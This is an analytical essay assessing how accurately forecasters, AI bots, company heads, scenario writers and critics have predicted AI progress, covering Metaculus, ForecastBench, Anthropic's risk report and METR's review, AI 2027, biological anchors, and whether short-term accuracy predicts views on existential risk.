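Metaculus analysed all 152 of its AI questions that had resolved by 2023. Its forecasts on them were clearly better than chance but worse than its average on other subjects. So a reader in 2023 had reason to take a Metaculus forecast about AI seriously, but to trust it less than the site's overall record would suggest.

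The study of a million forecasts seems to point the other way, because the platforms in it overestimated the chance of technological events. The difference may arise because many technology contracts are about whether a company will launch a product or reach a startling milestone by a certain date, and companies are often late. Benchmark questions are usually about how high the best score will be, which the platforms underestimated. Anyone applying a correction therefore needs to know which kind of question it was based on.

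### Professionals against bots

Metaculus also compares human forecasters with AI systems in a project called FutureEval. Developers enter bots, which are usually general-purpose language models with added instructions and search tools. Metaculus selects professional forecasters to answer some of the same questions before anyone knows the outcomes. Metaculus reports that 173 bots competed on 297 scored questions in spring 2026.

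Metaculus compares professionals with bots by combining the forecasts of ten professionals into one team forecast and those of the ten best bots into another. The head-to-head score on a yes-or-no question is 100 times the natural logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities the two teams gave to the actual outcome. If the professionals lead by 20 points, they typically gave the actual outcome a probability about 22 percent higher than the bots did, such as 61 percent instead of 50.

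| Period | Professionals' lead, points per question | Extra probability they typically gave to the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| July to September 2024 | 11.3 | 12% |
| October to December 2024 | 8.9 | 9% |
| January to March 2025 | 17.7 | 19% |
| April to June 2025 | 20.0 | 22% |
| Spring 2026 | 1.25 | 1.3% |
| Summer 2026 | 0.26 | 0.3% |

Neither of the 2026 leads was statistically significant. For spring, Metaculus gives a 95 percent range from a professional lead of 4.9 points to a bot lead of 2.4. Ben Wilson (2026) titled his analysis of that season *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone*, and by summer the gap had almost closed. The swings in earlier seasons are probably mostly noise, but the fall from 20 points to about 1 is too large for noise to explain.

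The Metaculus Cup, which people and bots enter individually, shows the same trend. An AI system from the company Preseen came third in spring 2026. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that by 20 August a bot was leading the summer contest and bots held five of the top ten places. A year earlier, de Neufville had written that language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters. He has been working with Preseen, so he has a stake in the matter, but anyone can check the leaderboard.

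Some start-ups make much bolder claims. One founder told Scott Alexander that his AI had turned $35 into $2 million on Kalshi in seven months (*The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, 2026). Alexander believes him. But people whose bots lost money are less likely to talk about it, so the story is much weaker evidence than results from a tournament that publishes every entrant's score.

### Does anyone beat the price?

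ForecastBench, the test on which AI systems and superforecasters had nearly identical scores, draws half its questions from platforms and markets and generates the other half from data series such as share prices. The Forecasting Research Institute announced the result in July 2026 in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. An AI system called Cassi was also ahead of the superforecasters on the market questions, but if the two were equally accurate, luck would produce a lead at least that large 41 percent of the time. The institute therefore said the evidence pointed more to parity than to AI superiority.

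Good Judgment, the company that sells superforecasts, disagreed. It had already argued in *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* that the superforecasters had worked under conditions that didn't suit them. They answered many questions in a hurry, in a single round in July 2024. They didn't work in teams or revise their answers, and each question had about eight forecasters, while the company normally uses at least 16. The benchmark also tests only yes-or-no questions, while most of the company's clients need a range of outcomes and the reasoning behind the forecast.

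In *Not So Fast*, its reply to the July announcement, Good Judgment added that many of the "market" questions don't need much judgment. One asked whether Messi would score more goals than Ronaldo at the World Cup. The company also complained that AI systems could copy the market. ForecastBench includes a recent market price in its instructions for these questions, and GPT-4.5's forecasts correlated at 0.994 with the prices it saw.

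The objection about copying market prices applies to people too. The superforecasters also saw those prices, and one wrote that the current price of 36 percent seemed "about right". A better test for both groups is how much their forecasts improved on the market price.

In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) compared 527 ForecastBench entries with the market price, using the benchmark's own scoring rule. 442 entries were significantly worse, and none was significantly better after a correction for the number of tests.

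Dominus set aside 437 entries that were clearly worse than the price before the correction, which left 90. Luck alone would produce about two apparent winners among those 90, and there were two, Cassi and the superforecasters' median forecast.

Even so, Cassi and the superforecasters probably do know a little more than the market. Other people had singled them out before Dominus ran the test, so he didn't pick them from the 527 entries for their high scores. Taken separately, Cassi's result would arise by luck about 0.4 percent of the time and the superforecasters' about 1.7 percent. The test also favored the market, because it compared them with the price on the day forecasts were due, which was ten days newer than the price in their instructions. But only 57 of the superforecasters' market questions have resolved, so the size of their advantage is very uncertain.

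Most AI forecasters look much less impressive by this standard. On ForecastBench's scale, always answering 50 percent scores 50. The organisers' own test models scored 51.5 on market questions when they weren't shown the market price, and 68.1 when they were. Copying the price would have scored 70.9.

Scores from different dates are also hard to compare. Between April and August 2026, the superforecasters' published score on market questions fell from 80.3 to 75.6, although they had made no new forecasts. The pool of questions had become harder, and the organisers' formula rescaled everyone's score.

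Policymakers also need answers to questions that these tests leave out, such as how much a proposed law would reduce some risk. About a year before Alexander (2026) wrote *The AI Forecasting Agenda* in November, the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on conditional questions, which ask what will happen if something else happens first. The systems did significantly worse on these than on ordinary questions. The experts Alexander spoke to expected gradual improvement, but thought AI was still behind top superforecasters on conditional questions.

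### Five percent

Alexander says that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best human forecasters on ordinary questions, but he calls AI a "forecasting anomaly". In the summer of 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave a 5 percent chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem that year. In September, OpenAI published its solution to one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem.

This miss follows many others in the same direction, on Metaculus's benchmark questions, in the 2022 tournament and on the expert panel. On its own it would prove little, because an event with a 5 percent chance should happen one time in 20. Some experts told Alexander they don't think there is anything special about AI to explain, but others think there is.

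The AI forecasters made the same mistake as the human ones. These systems are trained on human writing and are often given the crowd's forecast before they make their own, so when they agree with a human crowd, that is only weak evidence that the crowd is right.

The million-forecast study would not have helped either. It recommends correcting for the platforms' known biases, which for technology means lowering the probability. That correction would have moved the Millennium Prize forecast below 5 percent, even further from the truth.

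## How AI companies, scenario writers, warners and sceptics have done

Forecasters on platforms and panels answer questions that someone else has written. Company heads, campaigners and critics choose what to predict and how to word it, so their records are short and full of gaps. The same test still applies to all of them, which is to compare their dated statements with what happened and see whether, and by how much, they expected it too soon or too late.

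Dividing the time an event took by the time the forecaster allowed helps show the size of the error. If someone expects an event in six months and it takes twelve, the ratio is 2. A six-month delay on a ten-year forecast gives a ratio of only 1.05, which is a minor error.

### Altman, Amodei and Musk

The table lists some well-known statements, with their dates, by the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic and by Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and founded the AI company xAI. Because these statements are well known, they are probably more startling than most of what these people have said.

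| Speaker and date | Prediction | Time allowed | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altman, March 2021 | Programs will read legal documents and give medical advice | 5 years | True, with years to spare |
| Altman, March 2021 | AI will make new scientific discoveries | More than 10 years | True within 6 |
| Altman, June 2025 | Systems that can work out novel insights will "likely" arrive | During 2026 | True |
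| Amodei, July 2023 | A substantial risk that AI will help many more people carry out biological attacks | 2 to 3 years | About on time, by the companies' own assessments |
| Amodei, March 2025 | AI writes 90 percent of code | 3 to 6 months | 14 to 18 months, at Anthropic only |
| Musk, April 2019 | Over a million Tesla robotaxis on the road | By the end of 2020 | A small service in one city in June 2025 |
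| Musk, July 2020 | AI vastly smarter than humans | Under 5 years | Missed |
| Musk, March 2024 | AI smarter than any single human | By the end of 2025 | Missed |

Altman does better here than on the AI Forecast Ledger, which lists one forecast of his, from January 2025, and marks it wrong. He had said that AI agents "may" join the workforce that year, so a scorer who excludes forecasts hedged with "may" would have to exclude it. His worst error in the table was underestimating how soon AI would make new scientific discoveries. In 2021 he expected them in the decades after 2031, but by October 2026 AI had solved hundreds of open problems in mathematics.

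Amodei's warning about biological weapons is harder to score. In May 2025 Anthropic released a model under stricter safeguards because it could not rule out that the model would meaningfully help someone trying to make such a weapon, and OpenAI raised its rating for this risk the same year. That is roughly what he told the Senate to expect. But both companies were judging their own products, and a rating of what a model might do doesn't show that the number of capable attackers has risen.

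Musk's forecasts about cars are the worst in the table. The million robotaxis were due within 20 months. After 74 months Tesla had a few cars carrying passengers in Austin, with an employee on board. That is a tiny fraction of what he promised, and the ratio is already above 3.7. His dates for superhuman AI have moved less than people tend to assume. In 2020 he implied mid-2025, in 2024 he said the end of 2025, and in January 2026 he said the end of 2026 or at the latest 2027. If the latest forecast is right, which it may well not be, his 2020 forecast would have a ratio of about 1.5 and would be far closer than the 2061 date that AI researchers gave in 2016.

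Todd thinks company leaders have been slightly too optimistic. As a rule of thumb, he says, what they expected in six months tended to arrive in six to 18, so the ratio of actual to predicted time was between 1 and 3. Amodei's code forecast fits, with a ratio of 2.3 to 3 if we use the end of his range as the predicted time. The Google DeepMind chief's claim about a Millennium Prize Problem also fits, at 1.1. Musk's robotaxi forecasts don't fit, but Todd's rule describes 18 months in which AI software improved very fast, and it gives no reason to think the same correction would work for cars or employment.

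Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, made the open forecast that will be easiest to mark. He gave a 60 percent or higher chance that an AI model will fully train its successor by the end of 2028, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). Unlike most of the statements above, his forecast has both a probability and a date, but "fully" should be defined soon.

### Whether money explains the errors

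All of these men gain if people believe that powerful AI is close, because the belief attracts investors, customers and staff. If this incentive biased their forecasts, those forecasts should be too early and less accurate than those of people with nothing to sell.

AI company leaders mostly expect things too soon, but people with much less to gain have made larger errors by expecting them too late. The researchers surveyed in December 2024 expected the Millennium Prize result about 28 years too late, while DeepMind's chief was off by two months. In 2021, when he was already running OpenAI, Altman also predicted that AI's scientific discoveries would come later than they did.

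Executives also know things that outsiders don't, because they see models before release. Some people were shocked in November 2026 to learn how fast Anthropic's research was moving. In Mowshowitz (2026), *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz replied that insiders had been saying for some time that what they could see implied short timelines, and wondered why anyone had expected the evidence to show something else. ("RSI" is recursive self-improvement, AI building better AI.)

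The people with the strongest motive to exaggerate are also the best informed, and we can't fully separate the effects of motive and knowledge by looking at their track records. Motive probably matters more in Musk's predictions about self-driving cars. Tesla was charging customers in advance for self-driving software, and his errors were large, repeated and all in the direction that helped sales, although an honest enthusiast could have made the same errors.

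Sarma and colleagues sensibly recommend that forecasting institutions be independent of the organisations whose futures they predict. But independent forecasters can lack facts that only the company has, as a dispute about Anthropic shows.

### Anthropic's August report

Companies also make statements as institutions, in documents that lawyers and safety staff have reviewed. One threshold in Anthropic's safety policy concerns AI speeding up AI research. As Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, the company meets this threshold if it observes or expects its models to be improving at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and if AI is plausibly the reason.

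In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research a good deal, but by less than a factor of 2. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a private version of the report in which the company was less sure. Its central estimate was just under 2, which it thought more likely too high than too low, but it also wrote that an overall speedup of more than 2 seemed plausible.

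METR, the organisation that measures how long a task AI can complete, read both versions. It calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the company's own leading indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, its staff agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold. METR judged that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration", according to Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, outside research group says*.

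Anthropic's sentence may have been literally true, but nobody can measure the speed-up well enough to tell 1.97 from 2. Most of the METR team concluded that by October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but they would not have been surprised by 1.3 times or 3 times. Their main analysis of benchmark scores gave 1.9, with a range of 1.5 to 2.8, and other reasonable assumptions about the difficulty of the tasks gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9. With that much uncertainty, Anthropic's public statement that it was below 2 needed the hedge that the private version had.

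Anthropic had no immediate comment for Chan and Huamani, but Sam McCandlish, the co-founder responsible for its safety policy, replied on X. He wrote, Brinsa reports, that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up the research. In these remarks he did not defend the August wording. Five days after METR's review, Anthropic said in a filing for its planned share sale that it had met the threshold. According to Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, it based this on the models it expects to build and its overall rate of progress, not on anything it had seen in its current models. The company could therefore maintain that it had been right in August.

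It isn't obvious which answer would have served the company's interests. It was about to sell shares, and investors might like to hear that research is accelerating, but regulators might not. The August statement erred in the opposite direction from Amodei's forecast about code, so it would have been wrong to correct it on the assumption that companies exaggerate. It is better to ask, before looking at the outcome, which answer would have suited the speaker in that particular document.

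The August report was the second in a row to get a poor review. In May, METR (2026) had found that the previous report, from February, did not adequately support its conclusion about the same kind of risk, and expected Anthropic to revise it. Two reports are a short track record, but Anthropic deserves some credit for making one possible, because it gave METR about 11 weeks of access to internal data and let METR publish criticism.

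Readers still have to take METR's word for a lot. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers go faster. METR takes no payment from the companies it assesses, though they give it access and free use of their models. It also doesn't seem to have been looking for this result. Mowshowitz writes that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, and that the safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. So independent people who follow the subject closely were also surprised by how fast things were moving.

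### AI 2027

In April 2025 a small nonprofit, the AI Futures Project, published *AI 2027*, a month-by-month story in which AI takes over AI research during 2027 and superhuman systems follow within the year. Its lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, had left OpenAI over safety concerns. The story gives many figures with dates, so its accuracy is unusually easy to check.

The authors grade their scenario by comparing the pace of real progress with the pace in the story. If a score reaches some level eight months after publication in the story but takes ten in reality, progress on that measure has run at 80 percent of the story's pace. They do this for each number they can check and combine the results. Early in 2026 they put the pace for the previous year at very roughly 65 percent, and by the middle of the year, Todd reports, at 70 to 90 percent. Todd considers the scenario one of the most accurate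 forecasts anyone made.

In the story, AI that can do the work of the best programmers appears in March 2027, about 23 months after publication. At 90 percent of the story's pace, that would take 26 months, and at 70 percent it would take 33, moving the date to between June 2027 and January 2028. This calculation assumes a constant pace, but in the story progress speeds up.

The combined figure hides errors in opposite directions. The authors expected AI to solve 85 percent of SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems, by the middle of 2025, but the best score at the end of the year was 80.9 percent. Their revenue forecast was much too low. They expected the largest AI company to be earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning around $65 billion.

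A pace below 100 percent also doesn't mean that the authors expected too much, because they wrote the story around the course of events they thought most likely, and their median dates were later. For example, someone might give an event a 25 percent chance of happening in 2027, 20 percent in 2028, 10 percent in 2029 and 45 percent after that. The most likely year is 2027, but the median is 2029. If the event happened in 2028, it would come a year later than in a story based on the most likely year, but a year earlier than the median forecast.

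The revisions to *AI 2027* have been less impressive than the original. At the end of 2025 its authors published a new model that put the full automation of coding about three years later, mainly because they now expected AI to speed up research less before that point. Less than a year later METR found that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research a great deal, and Mowshowitz puts that speed-up several months ahead of the *AI 2027* timeline. The comparison is loose, since METR measured progress on benchmarks and the multiplier in *AI 2027* measures progress in algorithms. But the authors seem to have lowered their estimate of the speed-up when they should have kept or raised it. They brought their dates forward again during 2026.

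A fair record of the group has to include the December 2025 forecast as well as the famous one, which gets most of the attention partly because it has held up. The revisions are not a reason to think less of the people who made them.

### The number that sank biological anchors

Ajeya Cotra's 2020 model was the most careful attempt of its time to estimate when people would build transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. Cotra was then at Open Philanthropy and is now at METR. Her model has three steps.

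1. Estimate how much computation it would take to train such a system with the methods of 2020. Cotra used several comparisons from biology, from the computation a human brain does while growing up to all the computation done by nervous systems over the course of evolution.
2. Reduce that figure each year, as researchers find training methods that need less computation.
3. Project how much computation a developer can afford, from the price of chips and the amount people will spend, and find the year in which it becomes enough.

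She gave each comparison a weight and arrived at a median of about 2050.

The second step contained the worst error. Cotra assumed that better methods would halve the computation needed every two to three years. The only study available had found a halving every 16 months, but it covered image recognition, and she rounded towards slower progress. Later work by Epoch AI put the halving time for language models at around eight months. Over six years, the difference is very large:

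| Computation needed halves every | Gain over six years |
|---|---|
| 30 months (the middle of Cotra's range) | about 5-fold |
| 16 months (the image study) | about 23-fold |
| 8 months (the later estimate) | 512-fold |

The first and last rows differ by a factor of nearly 100 because of one input. Even if she had rounded the other way, her date would still have been much too late.

Some people doubt that it was an honest mistake about one number. They think a forecast of 2030 would have sounded mad in 2020, and that if this input had come out higher, Cotra would have adjusted another until the answer looked respectable again. They point to her 2022 update, which moved the median to about 2040. She attributed most of the change to thinking and talking with people rather than to events, and opinion around her was moving in the same direction. The best reply is that only one study was available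 for this input, so she had very little room to adjust it. Both views could be partly true. When a model has many uncertain inputs, the modeller's sense of what is reasonable can affect the result, whether or not she notices.

The model's main forecast can't be judged yet, because 2050 is a long way off. But one of its inputs has proved wrong, and Cotra no longer holds its conclusion. She now reads METR's findings as showing that Anthropic had crossed its threshold by early November. She also points out that if the acceleration compounds, an extrapolation she calls naive gives superintelligence within a year, far sooner than 2050, though this is not her forecast.

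### Yudkowsky and Hinton

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-wrote the book behind the *If Anyone Builds It* site, has warned for more than 20 years that AI will probably kill everyone. In June 2022 Ben Garfinkel, a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI, published the essay *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*. He thought many people worried about AI were giving extra weight to Yudkowsky's very high risk estimates because of who he was, and that Yudkowsky's record didn't justify it.

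Two of the predictions in the essay have clear dates. In 1999 Yudkowsky expected powerful nanotechnology by 2010 at the latest, with human extinction as the default result. In 2001 he thought his small team would build an AI that surpassed humans between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010. Both predictions were badly wrong, and both dates were too early. Garfinkel also included Yudkowsky's side of a 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson. Yudkowsky had expected a small group with the right insights to pull suddenly ahead of everyone else without much computing power. The leading systems have instead come from companies that spend enormous sums on chips, and several of these companies have stayed fairly close to each other.

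Commenters replied that Garfinkel had picked out Yudkowsky's failed predictions. Yudkowsky was about 20 when he made the first two, and he has since told readers to treat anything he wrote up to 2001 as the work of a different person. He also took AI risk seriously when hardly any AI researchers did.

The critics are right that Garfinkel's essay is selective, so it shouldn't be read as a score of Yudkowsky's overall record. The selection is partly excusable because Garfinkel's readers already knew the other side and were deferring to Yudkowsky because of it. I think the critics are only half right about age, though a prediction made at 20 is weak evidence about a man in his forties.

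But in both his 1999 prediction and his present one, a new technology arrives suddenly and kills everyone by default, so the earlier prediction is more relevant than most things people say at that age.

His later record is better. In December 2021 he criticised Cotra's model at length and wrote that his own behaviour implied a median well before 2050. Cotra has since moved a long way in his direction. He also won the Mathematical Olympiad bet that the AI Forecast Ledger counts as a hit. He had said only that the chance was at least 16 percent, but that scores one bit better than the 8 percent given by the safety researcher Paul Christiano, and nearly three bits better than the superforecasters' 2.3 percent. He beat a well-informed opponent and the superforecasters, but only on a single question, about an event he may have thought unlikely himself.

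In his dated predictions, he expected far too much around 2000 and did better than his critics around 2021. None of these predictions tests his claim that superhuman AI would kill everyone.

In his full 2016 remark about radiologists, Geoffrey Hinton said deep learning would outperform them within five years, then added that it might take ten. The ten years ended in late 2026. Hinton told the *New York Times* in 2025 that he had spoken too broadly, had meant only the reading of images, and had been wrong about the timing but not the direction.

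He has a case on image reading. In a Swedish trial with about 106,000 women, breast screening with AI support found 29 percent more cancers than the usual method and cut radiologists' reading work by 44 percent. Radiologists still made the decisions, so the trial doesn't show that software alone does better, and breast screening is a small part of their job. His advice to stop training radiologists still looks bad. The Ledger cites a projection that the supply of radiologists in the United States will grow by about 26 percent between 2023 and 2055 and that the shortage will continue.

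Hinton has been wrong in the other direction too. Until a few years ago he thought AI cleverer than people was 30 to 50 years away, and he has since shortened that estimate sharply. He also spent decades working on neural networks when most of the field had given up on them. That was probably the best bet anyone in AI has made, but he gave no date or probability, so it can't be scored. Huang's claim that Hinton's predictions have all been wrong is false on any fair list of them.

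### Marcus and LeCun

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of the AI industry, published an article titled "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall" in March 2022. ChatGPT appeared eight months later, and GPT-4 four months after that. The headline gives no date or test for its claim, and Marcus has said he meant problems such as unreliability, which did persist. Still, anyone who took the headline as a guide to the next few years would have been badly misled.

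His specific predictions have often been right. In December 2022 he predicted that GPT-4 would still make things up and make foolish errors, and it did. For 2025 he predicted that companies would hype AI agents all year and that the agents would remain unreliable outside narrow uses. That was closer to what happened than Altman's hope that agents would change what companies produce. When Musk said in 2024 that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, Marcus offered to bet a million dollars against it. Musk didn't accept the bet, which Marcus would have won.

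Most of these correct predictions were that a fault would continue or that something dramatic would not happen yet. Always predicting no change would have got them right too. A sceptic shows skill by knowing which things will change, and Marcus has done worst at this. In July 2025 Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, forecast rapid progress by AI in mathematics. Marcus called the forecast "pure fantasy", but about 14 months later OpenAI published its Navier–Stokes solution. Todd calls Schmidt one of the few people who saw the progress coming.

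In fairness, nearly everyone thought this unlikely, though Marcus was more certain than most. Todd, who is far more bullish, gave it a 7 percent chance by December 2027, for a penalty of 3.8 bits. Marcus gave no number, but if "pure fantasy" means 1 percent, his penalty is 6.6 bits.

He has at least turned some of his scepticism into predictions that others can score. In 2022 he listed five things he thought AI still couldn't do in 2029, and offered Musk $100,000 if it managed three. They include following the plot of a film, working as a competent cook in an unfamiliar kitchen, and turning ordinary mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check. He looks very likely to be wrong about the mathematics, but not yet about the cooking.

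Yann LeCun's clearest miss came in January 2022, when he said that no system trained only on text, not even a "GPT-5000", would ever learn that pushing a table also moves the object on it. Within about a year, chatbots trained on text were correctly answering questions about situations like this.

He has also offered a mathematical argument that language models can't work for long tasks. They produce text one piece at a time. If each piece has a chance *e* of taking the answer irretrievably off course, the chance that *n* pieces all stay on course is

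(1 − *e*)ⁿ.

If the chance of an error in each piece, *e*, is one in a thousand, the chance of having no errors is 37 percent after 1,000 pieces and about 1 in 22,000 after 10,000. The algebra is right, but the result depends on errors being independent and impossible to correct. Models now often detect a mistake and go back to fix it, and by May 2026 one had an 80 percent success rate on software tasks that take an expert three hours.

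LeCun has also been right about important things. Like Hinton, he worked on neural networks through the years when they were unfashionable. In 2016 he compared intelligence to a cake, in which most of the cake was learning from raw data without human labels and learning from rewards was only the cherry on top. Developers later built language models in much that way, with most of the training devoted to predicting raw text, though learning from rewards has since become much more important than his comparison implied.

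His main forecasts are still open. He expects human-level AI in about a decade. In January 2025 he predicted that the present kind of language model had three to five years left, and that within five nobody in their right mind would use one as the central part of an AI system. That prediction can be checked between 2028 and 2030. He now runs a company that is trying to build the replacement, so he has as much at stake in his forecast as Altman and Amodei have in theirs.

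## Whether accuracy on near-term questions carries over to long-term risk

Predicting benchmark scores differs in three ways from estimating how likely AI is to wipe out humanity by 2100. Extinction depends on governments, armies and companies as well as on software. The estimate looks decades ahead instead of months. It also concerns the harm AI will cause rather than what AI will be able to do. Someone who predicts benchmark scores well could stay accurate despite one of these differences but not another.

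Forecasting skill seems to carry over only partly to a new subject. Tetlock's better-calibrated political experts lost some of their advantage outside their specialty, and the superforecasters, despite their excellent record on politics, predicted AI benchmark results less accurately than domain experts did.

### The test in the 2022 tournament

Participants in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament answered questions that would be resolved within a few years and also gave probabilities of disaster by 2100, so that the organisers could see whether people who do well on short-term questions take a particular view of long-term risk. The organisers defined a "catastrophe" as the death of at least 10 percent of the world's population within five years.

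| Median probability by 2100 | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 9% | 20% |
| Extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% |
| Extinction caused by AI | 0.38% | 3% |

The first two rows come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. The experts in the last row are AI specialists, and their figure is about eight times the superforecasters'. Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, gave the AI figures as 6 and 1 percent in an interview with Rodriguez and Harris (2024), *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. Those numbers match the medians for all causes, so he probably misspoke.

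The experts were not typical of their professions. About 42 percent had been to an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9 percent of the superforecasters, and about half of the experts dropped out before the end.

After 38 questions had resolved, the Forecasting Research Institute compared each participant's accuracy with their estimates of various long-term risks. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that the correlations were all close to zero and none was statistically significant. The researchers also sorted participants into four groups by accuracy and took the median risk estimate in each. The more accurate groups did not give consistently higher or lower estimates. Accuracy on the resolved questions therefore gave policymakers no reason to trust either the worried or the unworried participants more.

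However, the participants who were best at predicting other participants' answers, another measure of ability, gave lower probabilities of catastrophe and extinction from every source. They may have understood the arguments on both sides better. The result could also be an artefact, because people often assume that others think as they do, so anyone whose own estimate is close to the group's will easily guess the group's answer.

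### How much to read into a correlation near zero

With 169 people, two unrelated quantities will show a correlation between −0.15 and 0.15 about 95 percent of the time. That rules out a strong link between risk estimates and scores on these 38 questions. But the scores are a noisy measure of skill. If luck accounts for three quarters of the variation in them, a true correlation of 0.3 between skill and risk estimates would shrink to about 0.15, and the researchers would miss it about half the time.

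The risk estimates are noisy too. When the institute asked members of the public to give the chance of extinction as odds (such as "1 in 1,000") instead of a percentage, their estimates were about a million times lower. One of its employees thought the wording would have affected the tournament's participants less, which seems likely, but nobody has measured how much less.

The mixture of questions may also have hidden a correlation between accuracy and worry about AI. Participants who expected fast technological change in general would have done well on AI and badly on hydrogen and carbon capture. If they were also the ones most worried about AI, their good and bad scores would have cancelled out. Repeating the comparison on the AI questions alone would avoid this, but there were few of them and they mostly depended on the same advance in language models.

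Even a perfectly measured correlation of zero wouldn't show that short-term skill is useless for judging long-term risk. The researchers compared short-term accuracy with people's beliefs about 2100, because nobody can yet check whether those beliefs are right. If the true risk were near the middle of everyone's estimates, the people most accurate on short-term questions could all be right about it and still have the same median as everyone else. But they should then agree with each other more closely than the others do, so the spread of estimates within each of the four groups would be worth publishing alongside the medians.

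The next large batch of questions resolves in 2030. One is whether Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who wrote *Superintelligence*, will by then have affirmed that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters put the probability at 1 percent and experts at 9 percent. If he has, the experts will have given the outcome nine times as much probability as the superforecasters did. If he hasn't, the superforecasters will have given it only 1.09 times as much as the experts did, so this question could help the experts' relative record far more than hurt it.

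Other questions due that year cover labour force participation in rich countries and the share of American GDP that comes from software and information services. They should show whether the people who foresaw what AI could do also foresaw its economic effects. The institute will also be able to check whether the forecasters who were more accurate on the 2024 questions were more accurate on the 2030 ones, and it plans to do the same for 2050. The results won't show who was right about extinction by 2100, but if forecasting skill doesn't last even eight years, it would be hard to argue that it lasts for 78.

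### Forecasts made decades ahead

In 2019 Luke Muehlhauser looked for evidence that anyone can forecast ten or more years ahead. In Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be*, he concluded that past attempts teach very little. Many of the forecasts are too vague to mark. For example, one forecast from 1964 was that automation would have advanced to "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by 2000, but it is unclear whether a computer that can only beat people at chess would count. Forecasters rarely gave probabilities, and hardly anyone recorded what a simple rule would have predicted. As far as he could tell, the organisers of even the best-known forecasting exercises never went back to check their forecasts.

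Tetlock's work avoids most of these faults but mostly covers short periods. The superforecasters earned their status largely on questions that ran for one to six months. In his earlier study of political experts, accuracy fell towards chance for forecasts five years ahead, though Muehlhauser found the fall smaller than he had assumed from how people described it. Tetlock wrote in 2015 that there was no evidence that anyone could predict geopolitics or economics ten years ahead, apart from the obvious and some lucky hits.

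In 1988 and 1997, Philip Tetlock asked experts and generalists how likely various countries were to declare themselves nuclear powers, with at least one verified test explosion, within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997 he also asked about changes to national borders. The last of these forecasts came due in 2022, and Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues scored them in *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics* (2024). Specialists beat generalists at predicting the spread of nuclear weapons, but not at predicting border changes. Accuracy also fell faster over longer time spans on topics where expertise had given no advantage at short range.

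That last finding is encouraging for someone listening to AI experts, because it suggests that people who do better than others on questions about the next year in a field may keep part of their lead on longer-range questions in the same field. But the comparison rests on only two topics. Tetlock and colleagues acknowledge other weaknesses, including small samples, a flawed probability scale and forecasters who had little time to think. They also classified people as experts based on postgraduate education and whether the topic was central to their professional identity.

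The result depends on some events that could easily have gone differently. The experts' advantage grew when the researchers rescored the forecasts as though Iran had acquired a nuclear weapon before 2022, and disappeared when they rescored them as though there had been a nuclear war.

In *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI*, the forecaster Nuño Sempere writes that the experts' Brier score at 25 years, 0.07, "isn't terrible". It is hard to say more without the base rate. If 8 percent of the events happened, someone who knew only that figure and gave every event an 8 percent chance would also score about 0.07. Tetlock had also deliberately picked things that, unlike AI, change slowly, in between 5 and 25 percent of cases over 25 years, to give forecasters a chance.

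Long horizons also bring in an arithmetical mistake that short questions never expose. If an event has a probability *f* of happening in any one year, and the years are independent, the chance that it happens at least once in *T* years is

1 − (1 − *f*)ᵀ.

A risk of 0.1 percent a year comes to about 7.5 percent over the 78 years from 2022 to 2100. People tend to underestimate how quickly risk builds up, and some give the yearly figure for the whole period. Someone who does this could be perfectly calibrated about next year and still underestimate the long-term risk by a factor of 75.

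### From what AI can do to the harm it does

After the tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI. The worried group, all domain experts, put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20 percent. An existential catastrophe means extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. The sceptics, mostly superforecasters, put the chance at 0.12 percent. Their estimates barely changed, even though both sides spent perhaps 50 to 100 hours on the subject and, Karger thinks, understood each other's arguments by the end.

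They also largely agreed about what AI will be able to do. The sceptics gave a 90 percent chance, and the worried group 88 percent, that by 2100 AI would outperform people in at least 95 percent of economically relevant fields. Yet their estimates of the chance of catastrophe differed by a factor of about 170, and even a long record of predicting AI's abilities could not settle that disagreement.

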